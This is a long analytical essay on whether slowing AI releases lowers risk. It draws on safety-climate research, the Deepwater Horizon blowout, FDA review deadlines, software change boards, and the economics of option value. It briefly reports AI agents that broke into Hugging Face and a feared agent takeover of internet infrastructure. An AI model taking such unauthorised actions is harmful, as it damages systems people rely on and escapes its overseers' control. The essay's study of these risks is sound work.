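The largest body of evidence concerns ordinary workplace injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined results from 90 studies of factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces. Teams and organisations with a better safety climate had fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 across 13 samples. The correlation was weaker for individuals, at −0.14 across 27 samples.

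The two figures correspond to about 15% and 2% of the differences in accidents. Group results may be stronger because colleagues agree only when they have something definite to agree about, such as a manager who actually stops unsafe work. The difference may also be statistical, since most individuals have no accidents in a given year whether they are careful or not, but a group of a hundred people will have enough accidents for a pattern to appear.

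Christian and colleagues found that the link was stronger when injuries came from official records than when workers reported them. For groups, the correlations were −0.42 and −0.21 respectively, though the second figure is based on only two samples. This suggests that the link doesn't arise just because unhappy workers complain about both their managers and their injuries, since it should then be weaker with official records.

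The same analysis includes two measures more closely related to worry. Neuroticism, the anxious temperament that Gass measured in chief executives, correlated with accidents at 0.19 across 12 samples. The researchers had expected at most a weak link, because anxious people may notice danger sooner but may also worry too much to concentrate. Results varied so much that the link may be absent or reversed in some workplaces. Workers who thought their jobs were dangerous also had more accidents (0.18, across 15 samples), which is unsurprising because some jobs, such as roofing, are more dangerous than others and the people who do them know it.

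These figures are weak evidence that worry causes accidents and no evidence that it prevents them. They are consistent with Gass's finding that anxious chief executives recalled faulty products sooner, because a chief executive can order a recall, while an anxious machine operator may be unable to change anything and just be distracted.

Timing is a bigger problem. Suppose several workers at a factory break bones in winter, and the factory surveys its staff in spring. The staff will probably give management poor marks. A researcher who compares those marks with the winter's injuries will find a strong link, even if the factory's safety climate had nothing to do with the accidents.

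Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies of injuries before a survey from studies of injuries after it. For groups, past injuries predicted safety climate with a correlation of −0.29 across 10 samples, and climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 across 11. The researchers call the difference very small, and with so few samples it could be due to chance. Most likely, a good climate prevents some injuries, and injuries also change how people see the climate.

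For individuals, Beus and colleagues found 32 samples that compared people's survey answers with injuries they had already suffered, and only one study, of 49 workers, that compared answers with later injuries. So we can't tell from most of the evidence about individuals whether a better safety climate prevented injuries.

The nuclear study has a milder form of this problem. Workers answered the survey in mid-2010, after part of the period covered by that year's safety record. If a shutdown leads people to blame their training, that would explain why the link with training was so strong in 2010 and almost disappeared in 2011. The link with willingness to raise concerns held up in 2011, which makes that willingness more believable as a cause.

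Some results suggest that a good safety climate helps prevent injuries. Of the topics that Beus and colleagues could compare, management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of later injuries, at −0.30 across 10 samples. This commitment predicted later injuries somewhat better than past injuries predicted the commitment. Survey scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, perhaps because new managers, new equipment and the injuries themselves change the climate. A company therefore has little reason to rely on a single staff survey from some years ago.

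Injury counts are also flawed. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a bonus. A firm that frightens its workers can therefore record few injuries even if many occur, and the count might rise in the first year after a firm becomes more open simply because employees report more of their injuries.

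This makes it hard to tell from a low score how cautious an organisation is. An organisation may score badly right after a scare, when its managers are most alert.

### What the chief executive contributes

A worried chief executive rarely meets most of the people who do the dangerous work. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, describe a study, which Tucker helped conduct, that surveyed 2,714 employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organisations. The researchers found that chief executives affected front-line injuries indirectly, by influencing how much priority senior managers gave to safety. Those managers influenced supervisors, who influenced front-line employees.

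The summary gives no figure for the size of the effect, and a chain like this one is difficult to prove from surveys. The summary also lists ten questions that chief executives can use to judge themselves, including whether they think about safety when setting production schedules, consider it when promoting people, and give safety staff the power to do their jobs. None of the questions is about worry, and executives could answer yes or no to them whether or not they were worried.

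If AI companies work in the same way, we learn little from a chief executive's interviews unless we also know what the managers below have understood. A research manager whose promotion depends on finishing a model by June may hear the chief executive's speech about danger and carry on as before.

### Two surveys before blowouts

In November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, an oil platform off Norway, and spread under the platform, where any spark could have ignited it. The crew regained control of the well and nobody died, but Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered the leak one of the most serious incidents in the history of the country's offshore industry.

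In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?* (2009), the sociologist Stian Antonsen compared the platform workers' answers to a safety culture survey from before the blowout with what investigators found afterwards. The answers were broadly favourable. The investigators found that people had failed to follow procedures, assessed risks poorly and broken the rules on barriers, the layers of protection that keep oil and gas inside a well. They also found that managers had been too little involved. Antonsen doubted that surveys of this kind could predict such an accident.

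The workers may have answered the survey honestly. When everyone on a platform departs from a procedure in the same way, it stops feeling like breaking a rule. People also can't report a danger they haven't noticed, so a survey of their opinions will record their confidence despite the danger.

The second survey did find some warning signs. The drilling company Transocean hired consultants from Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships and rigs, to question staff onshore and on four rigs in March 2010. One of the rigs was the Deepwater Horizon, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. About five weeks later its well blew out, killing 11 people and causing one of the largest oil spills in history.

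Consultants had judged the Deepwater Horizon rig "relatively strong" in many aspects of safety management, according to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster. But 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt that there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The consultants also warned that Transocean's crews might be overconfident, believing they knew about all the hazards when they probably didn't. On the day of the blowout, the crew and BP's managers on the rig accepted a pressure test as proof that the well was sealed, although the readings indicated that it was not.

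The commission blamed management failures at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton, so even a perfect survey of Transocean's crew would have covered only part of the problem. We also can't tell whether the 46% was a warning without the answers from the other three rigs, and from many more that had no disaster. Perhaps half the workers on most rigs would have said the same.

Deepwater Horizon also raises a problem for the injury studies. On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. Measures that prevent many injuries, such as handrails and hard hats, don't prevent blowouts. The link between safety climate and injuries in Christian and colleagues comes mostly from common accidents, because researchers can count them. It may not hold for rare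 catastrophes, which people fear most from AI.

### Worry, trust or satisfaction?

Researchers disagree about what a safety climate questionnaire should contain. Beus and colleagues follow a definition that covers only how workers see their employer's safety policies, procedures and practices. They therefore count questions about how dangerous the job is, or about a worker's own attitude to safety, as contamination, and by this definition questions about worry should be excluded too. Half of the contaminated questionnaires they examined included questions about danger, and these questions made the link between safety climate and past injuries look stronger than it was.

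The rest is mostly trust in management, which is hard to separate from general satisfaction. In the nuclear survey, a site's score on management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with its total score, partly because 20 of the 60 statements were about management commitment. But only six were about willingness to raise concerns, and the score on those still had a correlation of 0.87 with the total. People who think well of their site seem to agree with nearly every statement. Christian and colleagues also found that workers who were satisfied with their jobs and committed to their employers had fewer accidents. The correlation was −0.17, about as strong as the one between accidents and an individual's view of the safety climate.

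Surveys can include direct questions about whether employees feel able to speak up, which is separate from whether they worry about accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that numerous surveys of the NRC's own staff had found too many people afraid of reprisals, even though part of the agency's job is to make sure that nuclear plant workers feel free to raise safety issues. Employees of a safety regulator presumably care about accidents, but many were evidently still afraid to speak.

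Workers who fear an accident have a reason to report a fault, but if they fear their boss, they also have a reason to hide it. These two kinds of worry probably have opposite effects on safety, and a survey that only asked people how worried they were would not distinguish them.

### What we know about staff at AI companies

Coxon and Hubinger have both voiced alarm about AI in public, but they are two people who chose to speak, so we can't infer from their remarks what the rest of Anthropic's staff think. A good survey would select staff at random and protect their identities, so that it also included people who are content or don't speak up.

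The culture scores that AI companies have received are based on company documents rather than surveys. In December 2025, the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It assessed 12 frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out which risks they test for and what they will do about the results. The frameworks were marked against 65 criteria, three of which concern culture, and full marks would mean an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

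On "tone from the top", meaning what leaders say about risk, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. On risk culture, the chip maker NVIDIA scored 75% and Anthropic and xAI 50%, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Scores for "speak-up culture" were more spread out. Anthropic and G42 got 90%, and Microsoft and xAI 75%. OpenAI got 25%, because it mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework but doesn't promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

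The reasons for these marks show their limits. Anthropic's 50% for risk culture reflects a promise of regular training in information security. xAI's reflects a statement that it may survey employees about their views on future developments in AI, rather than about whether they can question a launch. NVIDIA earned its higher mark by promising safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk, which sounds more like the habits Weick and Sutcliffe admired. Anthropic's high mark for speaking up rests on firmer promises, including anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a way to complain to the board about the executive in charge of the policy. Yet Transocean's workers also had ways to report hazards, and nearly half of those surveyed on the Deepwater Horizon thought that some colleagues were afraid to use them.

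Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without the test report its framework had led people to expect. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and they assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Rankings also depend on which evidence is considered. The AI Safety Index, which considers more than these documents, places Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead.

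Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a staff survey. Independent auditors would use confidential records and staff interviews to examine how AI companies make safety decisions. They would continuously check fast-changing matters, such as a model's behaviour, and periodically examine slower-changing ones, including safety culture, in depth. They would also review a company after a major release or a serious incident.

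Such auditors could not simply copy the nuclear study, which compared 63 sites that do much the same work, because there are only a few frontier developers. The auditors could instead compare teams within a company, or the same team before and after a launch. Employees who own shares in the company may also not want to lower its value with a bad report. Asking about events would help, because auditors can check the answers. They could ask an engineer when a colleague last objected to a launch and what happened next, then look up whether anyone ran another test or moved the date.

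## When does waiting lower the risk?

A developer that doubts its own safety argument should usually rate its system as more dangerous than the argument implies. But the higher rating doesn't change the system. Waiting doesn't change it either unless someone uses the time, and testing helps only if the results could change what the company does.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a company's engineers calculate that a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is really the chance of disaster if the engineers' argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, so the full calculation has two parts:

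P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of disaster if it is, the total comes to about 6 in 10,000:

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

That is six times the engineers' figure, and more than four fifths of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Refining their calculation until it gave 1 in 20,000 would barely change the total, but checking whether the argument holds could change it a lot.

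The correction matters most when the stated risk is very low. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk then rises to just over one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. For somebody who already puts the risk at 10%, a similar correction might raise the estimate only to 10.001%.

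So the formula is of little use to someone as worried as Hubinger. It is more useful against Amodei's view that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, because such a low estimate is only as reliable as the argument for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this view more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence.

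Careful people sometimes produce flawed arguments. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. A fisherman died from the fallout. Half a century later, a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States operated for five years under a safety report with a gap in it. The report's evidence included the Earth's survival of similar natural collisions, but if the Earth hadn't survived, nobody would have been here to notice. When two researchers corrected for this, they estimated an even lower risk than before, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

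The least well-supported number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Changing it from 5% to 0.1% in the example above lowers the total risk to about 1.1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to use for the colliders they discuss. They say that anyone who wants to use a low value should have to defend it. That seems right, but it means the formula is better for exposing false precision than for producing a number a company could act on.

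One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) finds the same objection irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

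A second argument can lower the risk, even though any argument might be wrong. Suppose the company's engineers find another argument for the same conclusion that also has a 1% chance of being flawed but shares no assumptions with the first. Both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times, which lowers the total risk from 6 in 10,000 to just over 1 in 10,000. Physicists did something similar for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If not, the black holes would probably keep their electric charge, and then natural ones would already have done visible damage. If that was wrong too, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

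One good use for a delay is to look for a second argument, which takes time to find. Finding one is good evidence only if the search could have failed, and if the company would have held back the model if no second argument had been found.

### What a test is worth

If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw and nobody knows which, a model picked at random has a 10% chance of being flawed. If a company leaves that model idle for six months, the chance is still 10%.

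Now suppose the company spends those months on a test that catches 70% of flawed models and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. Of the 1,000 models, 30 flawed and 855 sound ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 3.4% chance of being flawed (30 out of 885). The company gets this benefit only if it repairs or withholds the models that fail, because if it releases every model unchanged, a tenth of its releases are still flawed.

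A test also leads to mistakes of two kinds. The company would release 30 flawed models and withhold 45 sound ones. To weigh these errors we need to know what each costs, so let's say that a sound release is worth $100 million and a flawed one does $500 million of damage. Without the test, the company would expect to gain $40 million by releasing:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

If it tests first and releases only what passes, it can expect $70.5 million:

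0.855 × 100 − 0.03 × 500 = 70.5

The difference, $30.5 million, is the value of the information. The company should wait for the test if the test and the delay together cost less than that. Other tests would be worth more or less:

| Flawed models caught | Sound models wrongly failed | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% | $43 million |
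| 70% | 5% | 3.4% | 61% | $30.5 million |
| 20% | 5% | 8.6% | 31% | $5.5 million |
| 70% | 50% | 6.3% | 13% | Nothing |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | Nothing |

A test that fails flawed and sound models equally often gives no information about whether a model is flawed. A test that catches 70% of flaws but also fails half of the sound models gives some information, but not enough to change the company's decision here. With these costs, releasing makes sense whenever the chance of a flaw is below one in six, and a model that fails this test has only a 13% chance of being flawed. Waiting for the result would therefore cost money without any benefit, unless the test also showed engineers what to repair.

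A second test may not help either. If a model passes another test that also catches 70% of flaws, and the two tests' misses are unrelated, the chance of a flaw falls from 3.4% to about 1.1%. If the second test misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at about 3.4%. A real company also doesn't know what share of flaws its test catches. It could plant some flaws and count how many its testers find, but it can only plant kinds it has thought of, and the bridges Sibly and Walker studied fell because of effects their designers had overlooked.

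### Doubt that no result could settle

A more costly flaw changes the decision. If a flawed release did $1 billion of damage, the company would expect to lose $10 million by releasing without a test, so it should withhold the model. But releasing would make sense if the model passed the 70% test. A manager who wants to launch therefore has as much reason to pay for the test as one who is worried.

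At $3 billion, the test is worthless again, because even its best result leaves a 3.4% chance of a flaw, which is too high for a sensible company to release. For people who think a mistake could kill everyone, there may be no existing test that could justify release.

Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If rules required such a case, auditors would have to make contested judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and he expects they would approve dangerous models. If he is right, delaying deployment for testing might do harm by giving the company a certificate that makes everyone else less careful.

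A developer that doubts whether existing tests can assess its model can withhold the model until better tests exist, and help to develop them. It can also build a less capable model that existing tests can assess. Or it can launch anyway, perhaps because it expects a rival to do worse, but then it is no longer relying on the tests and ought to admit that. It makes no sense to run the tests and wait for the results if the developer will launch whatever they are.

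A company can find out whether its doubt is of this kind by writing down beforehand which results would stop a release and which would allow it. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes a version of this for the whole industry. A developer whose model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work, other developers would hear of the discovery and pause related work, and all would resume only once they reached certain safety thresholds. The scheme ties each pause to a result, but somebody still has to know where to set the thresholds, and Westover thinks nobody does.

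Doubt about whether to build AI at all is harder to link to a particular result. Amodei writes that he believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise would be easier to assess if he gave an example of a finding that would change his mind.

### Before a step that nobody can undo

Sometimes information arrives without the company having to pay for a test, and a company that hasn't yet committed itself can use it. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work that year, worked out what this is worth in decisions about wild land. People who leave a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but once they have flooded it they can't get it back. If they may learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth to them, leaving it alone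 has extra value, even if they don't mind taking risks.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and waiting offers a chance to learn more. A company that delays an irreversible step without learning anything therefore gains no quasi-option value.

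Publishing a model's weights is such a step. Say the model again has a 10% chance of a flaw, with the original costs of $100 million and $500 million. If the company runs the model on its own computers for six months first, it will find out for certain whether the flaw is there, but the delay costs $20 million in lost benefits. Publishing now is worth $40 million. Waiting is worth $70 million, because the company will publish only if the model is sound:

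0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70

Waiting is therefore better by $30 million. If the company waited and learned nothing, it would have $20 million, so learning is worth $50 million to a company that waits. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes these two kinds of value. The $50 million is the quasi-option value, and the $30 million is closer to what investment theorists mean by option value, because it accounts for the cost of delay. If the delay cost $60 million, learning would still be worth $50 million, but the company would do better to publish at once.

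The argument also holds only if waiting keeps both choices open. If a pause in AI would scare off investment for good, as wolajacy fears, then pausing is partly irreversible too, and the case for it weakens. Grace compares this fear to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, takes a middle position. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, and prefers a speed that governments could raise or lower according to how well society is coping. That would keep more options open than a halt, but only if someone can judge how well society is coping.

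### Learning from a small release

The calculation for the weights depended on the company running the model itself before publishing anything. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to develop, rather than only between all and nothing. AI companies usually have that choice, because they can start with a few customers.

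Developers can learn more from a small release than from a long wait. Suppose a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 5,000 conversations have about a 39% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 customers hold 50 conversations each, the chance that it appears is over 99%, and it would affect only about five conversations, compared with about 10,000 in a general release with 100 million conversations. Customers also try things that testers haven't thought of, so the advantage may be larger.

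Small incidents can also show whether the safety argument is any good. Ord and colleagues recommend using estimates that predict minor, common accidents as well as rare disasters, because people can check the predictions about common accidents. If a company's argument implies two minor incidents among the first thousand customers and there are 20, the company should trust it less about catastrophes too. Two incidents would be some reassurance, though a catastrophe may have different causes from small incidents, as the one on the Deepwater Horizon did.

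This works only if the company will notice the flaw and a few occurrences do little harm. It is a bad way to find out whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, because even one success would be unacceptable. It may also fail with models that can act on their own, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Westover's essay contains a good argument against keeping models in-house. A company that has to stop whenever a deployment looks dangerous has a reason to deploy less, and to avoid giving its models tasks on which they might misbehave. The public would then know less about what the best models can do, and might feel safer than it should.

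### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong, if companies spent it on alignment.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 10% and that researchers with good models to study can remove half of the remaining risk each year. After two years, the risk would be 2.5%. If weaker models let them remove only 5% of it each year, the risk after two years would still be about 9%. Amodei is surely right that these rates differ, because researchers can't study how a model deceives people or works in a group of agents unless they have a model that can do those things.

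But time has uses besides studying models. Amodei himself writes that slower progress would give the public more time to debate how to use AI, and people could have begun that debate in 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's recent delay is mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The security work didn't have to wait for better models either, since engineers can build much of it around any model, including a weak one. So Amodei has a good case that a pause in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, but a much weaker case that it would have been useless.

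Amodei's reasoning could also justify putting off a pause forever, because the models of 2029 will presumably make those of 2026 look primitive. It supports slowing down only when models are strong enough to learn from and still weak enough to study safely. Amodei thinks that time is now, and he may be right, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. If so, the period in which models meet both conditions may be short.

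Some people wanted to tie the pause to knowledge rather than a date. *We're not ready*, an essay from the early debate about pausing, says that a US moratorium on training larger models would probably be good if it lasted until there was a convincing, scientific way of bounding the risks. This condition makes the purpose of the pause clear. But the pause could last a very long time while chips kept improving, so companies might make a bigger jump in capability when it ended than they would have otherwise.

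There is more agreement about what companies should do with extra time today. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build new levels of AI safely, the ability to judge how risky they are, and the ability to hold back when necessary. Holding back gives companies time, which helps only if they use it to improve the other two abilities. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and moves the researchers involved to alignment and product improvement. Westover would also use the time to protect companies against spies from other governments and to develop a proper science of risk assessment.

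Whether one or two years would be enough is much less certain. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the research. Nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the risk, so neither he nor Amodei can point to much evidence. Amodei's proposals may not even provide the time he asks for. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) argues that the waiting period he suggests for using new models in AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months.

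In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei wants to slow down a little when he should stop the car. A driver in fog is safe at any speed that lets him stop within the distance he can see, so slowing down could be enough if developers could see some way ahead. Häggström's driver, however, can hardly see his own hand. Amodei evidently thinks developers can see further than that, and that studying today's models will help them see further still.

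## Where releases were slowed on purpose outside AI, did harm fall?

Harm has sometimes fallen when people outside AI slowed down, but it is hard to show that the extra time alone was responsible. In most studies, drugs that the US regulator approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, yet the drugs it reviewed fastest had fewer. Software companies that sent changes to an outside board worked more slowly but did not have fewer failures. Biologists who paused some of their own experiments in 1974 used the time to agree on precautions, and they still disagree about whether there was any harm to prevent.

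### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no binding time limit for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return required it to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. Drugs that treat serious conditions or clearly improve on existing treatments get a "priority" review of six months. Most others get ten months (12 before 1997). Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

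Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, used the deadlines to test the effects of hurrying. In 2008 he, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for later withdrawals and new "black-box" warnings, the strongest kind on a drug's label.

The near-deadline drugs did worse, but the FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes in a letter to the journal, said that the FDA's own records also contained errors, and kept his conclusion. In the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, given in Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*, severe safety problems emerged with 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of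 the 226 others. That is only about 13 drugs against 11, so moving a few drugs between the groups could change the result a good deal.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) extended the comparison to 337 drugs approved up to 2007. Drugs approved near their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The deadlines had clearly changed when the FDA made its decisions. With deadlines in place, the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in its sixth month of review as in its fourth. Before the deadlines existed, it was less likely to approve a drug in the sixth month than in the fourth.

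Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most damage at the end of a review, because that is when officials settle the label's wording and consult outside advisers. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels, and drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Even when a drug deserves approval, a hasty reviewer can cause harm by allowing too high a dose or failing to flag a dangerous combination with another medicine.

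The main objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so those approved near the deadline may have been riskier even without a rushed review. Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, but could match them only on characteristics they had measured.

FDA officials later ran their own test using an internal database of 219 drugs. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found no link between the timing of an approval and later warnings or withdrawals. The officials concluded that reviewers probably couldn't have seen these problems in the data they had. If so, more time with the same data would not have helped. The officials had better records than outsiders, but they also had an interest in the answer, and one of them, Clark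 Nardinelli, had helped write the agency's reply to Carpenter in 2008. The study also had only 11 withdrawals and 30 new warnings to examine, so it could have missed a real effect.

The same year brought a result that complicates both positions. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 for a median of almost 12 years. Near-deadline drugs had 1.9 times the rate of safety events, as Carpenter would expect. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest (0.46 times). A priority drug approved in its sixth month belongs to both groups, and for such a drug the two figures roughly cancel out:

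1.90 × 0.46 = 0.87

Perhaps the quick reviews were of simple drugs with strong evidence. Either way, a short review doesn't seem dangerous in itself, but it may be dangerous to end a review because the deadline has arrived when the reviewers still have questions.

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA makes 15% of its approvals in December, when an even spread would give about 8%. Other countries have a December peak too, and in China, Japan and South Korea approvals also jump in the week before Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalizations and deaths. The December drugs were no more novel than others and had not spent longer under review, which partly answers the objection about difficult drugs. Cohen and colleagues' estimate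 of 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year is very rough.

### What late approval costs patients

None of these studies counts how many patients suffer or die while a useful drug is under review. Cohen and colleagues admit that if regulators are generally too cautious, rushing approvals could be good for patients overall.

In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster drug reviews between 1998 and 2005 were worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies, after subtracting the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew. One of those drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis medicine that caused heart attacks. Philipson's team put its death toll at 1,349, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Most side effects are never reported to the FDA. A study of patients' medical records implies between 38,720 and 61,600 deaths, which would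 put the cost of Vioxx alone at $32 billion to $232 billion, more than the whole estimated gain.

An FDA official dismissed the higher death toll as the product of a mathematical model. No one knows whether a slower FDA would have rejected Vioxx, either. The deadlines may therefore have helped or hurt patients on balance, and the answer could depend on that one drug.

Patients' groups had campaigned for faster approval, especially of AIDS drugs. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said afterwards, "We have arrived in hell." The activist complained that faster approval had let toxic drugs reach patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

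### Approval boards and software failures

The FDA approves a few dozen new drugs a year, while a large software company may change its product many times a day. Before a change goes live, many companies send it to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote it. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has surveyed software workers for over a decade about how their teams release changes and what happens afterwards.

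Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported the early results in *Accelerate* (2018). Teams that needed outside approval took longer to get a change to users, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure and need fixing, was no lower. The data came from surveys between 2014 and 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still reaches the same conclusion.

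Organisations with formal outside approval were also 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers", according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. This is weaker evidence against outside approval than it seems, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and an extra approval step is bound to slow releases.

DORA also found that the teams releasing most often had lower failure rates than others, which surprised people who thought that fast meant sloppy. Small releases have an obvious advantage. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking something. If a team saves up 50 changes and releases them together, there is about a 40% chance that something breaks:

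1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

Releasing the changes one at a time doesn't alter that figure. But when something breaks, the engineers know which change caused the problem and can undo it in minutes, without searching through all 50 or withdrawing the other 49.

The surveys have serious limits. People choose whether to answer, and the same person usually reports both how the team works and how well it does. Engineers' skill may explain why some teams both release often and break little. Companies also sometimes set up a board because of a run of failures, as Octopus Deploy notes, so a board could be reducing failures somewhat even if its company's failure rate looked no better than average.

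Britain's financial regulator examined records of about a million software changes at financial firms. *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (High Scalability, 2023) reports that the firms' review boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and that some rejected none in 2019. A board that never rejects a change doesn't block any harmful ones, though engineers may prepare more carefully if they know it will review their work. But if boards improved preparation much, one would expect DORA to find fewer failures where boards review changes.

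The regulator also found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more successful changes. Kosli, which sells software for automating such controls, quotes the passage on its website.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* partly supports caution. The consultancy found that companies that managed changes well had much better availability, meaning their systems were running more of the time. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no such benefit. A board that examined only the few dangerous changes might do better, though DORA's figures don't show whether it would.

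### Code written with AI

In 2025 DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about AI, and 90% of them used it at work, up from 76% the year before. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) calls AI an amplifier because it strengthens good organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones.

People who used AI more reported that their teams released more software, which reversed the previous year's finding. They also reported more instability (RedMonk, 2025). DORA adjusted statistically for differences in people's traits, workplaces and processes, but it did not run an experiment.

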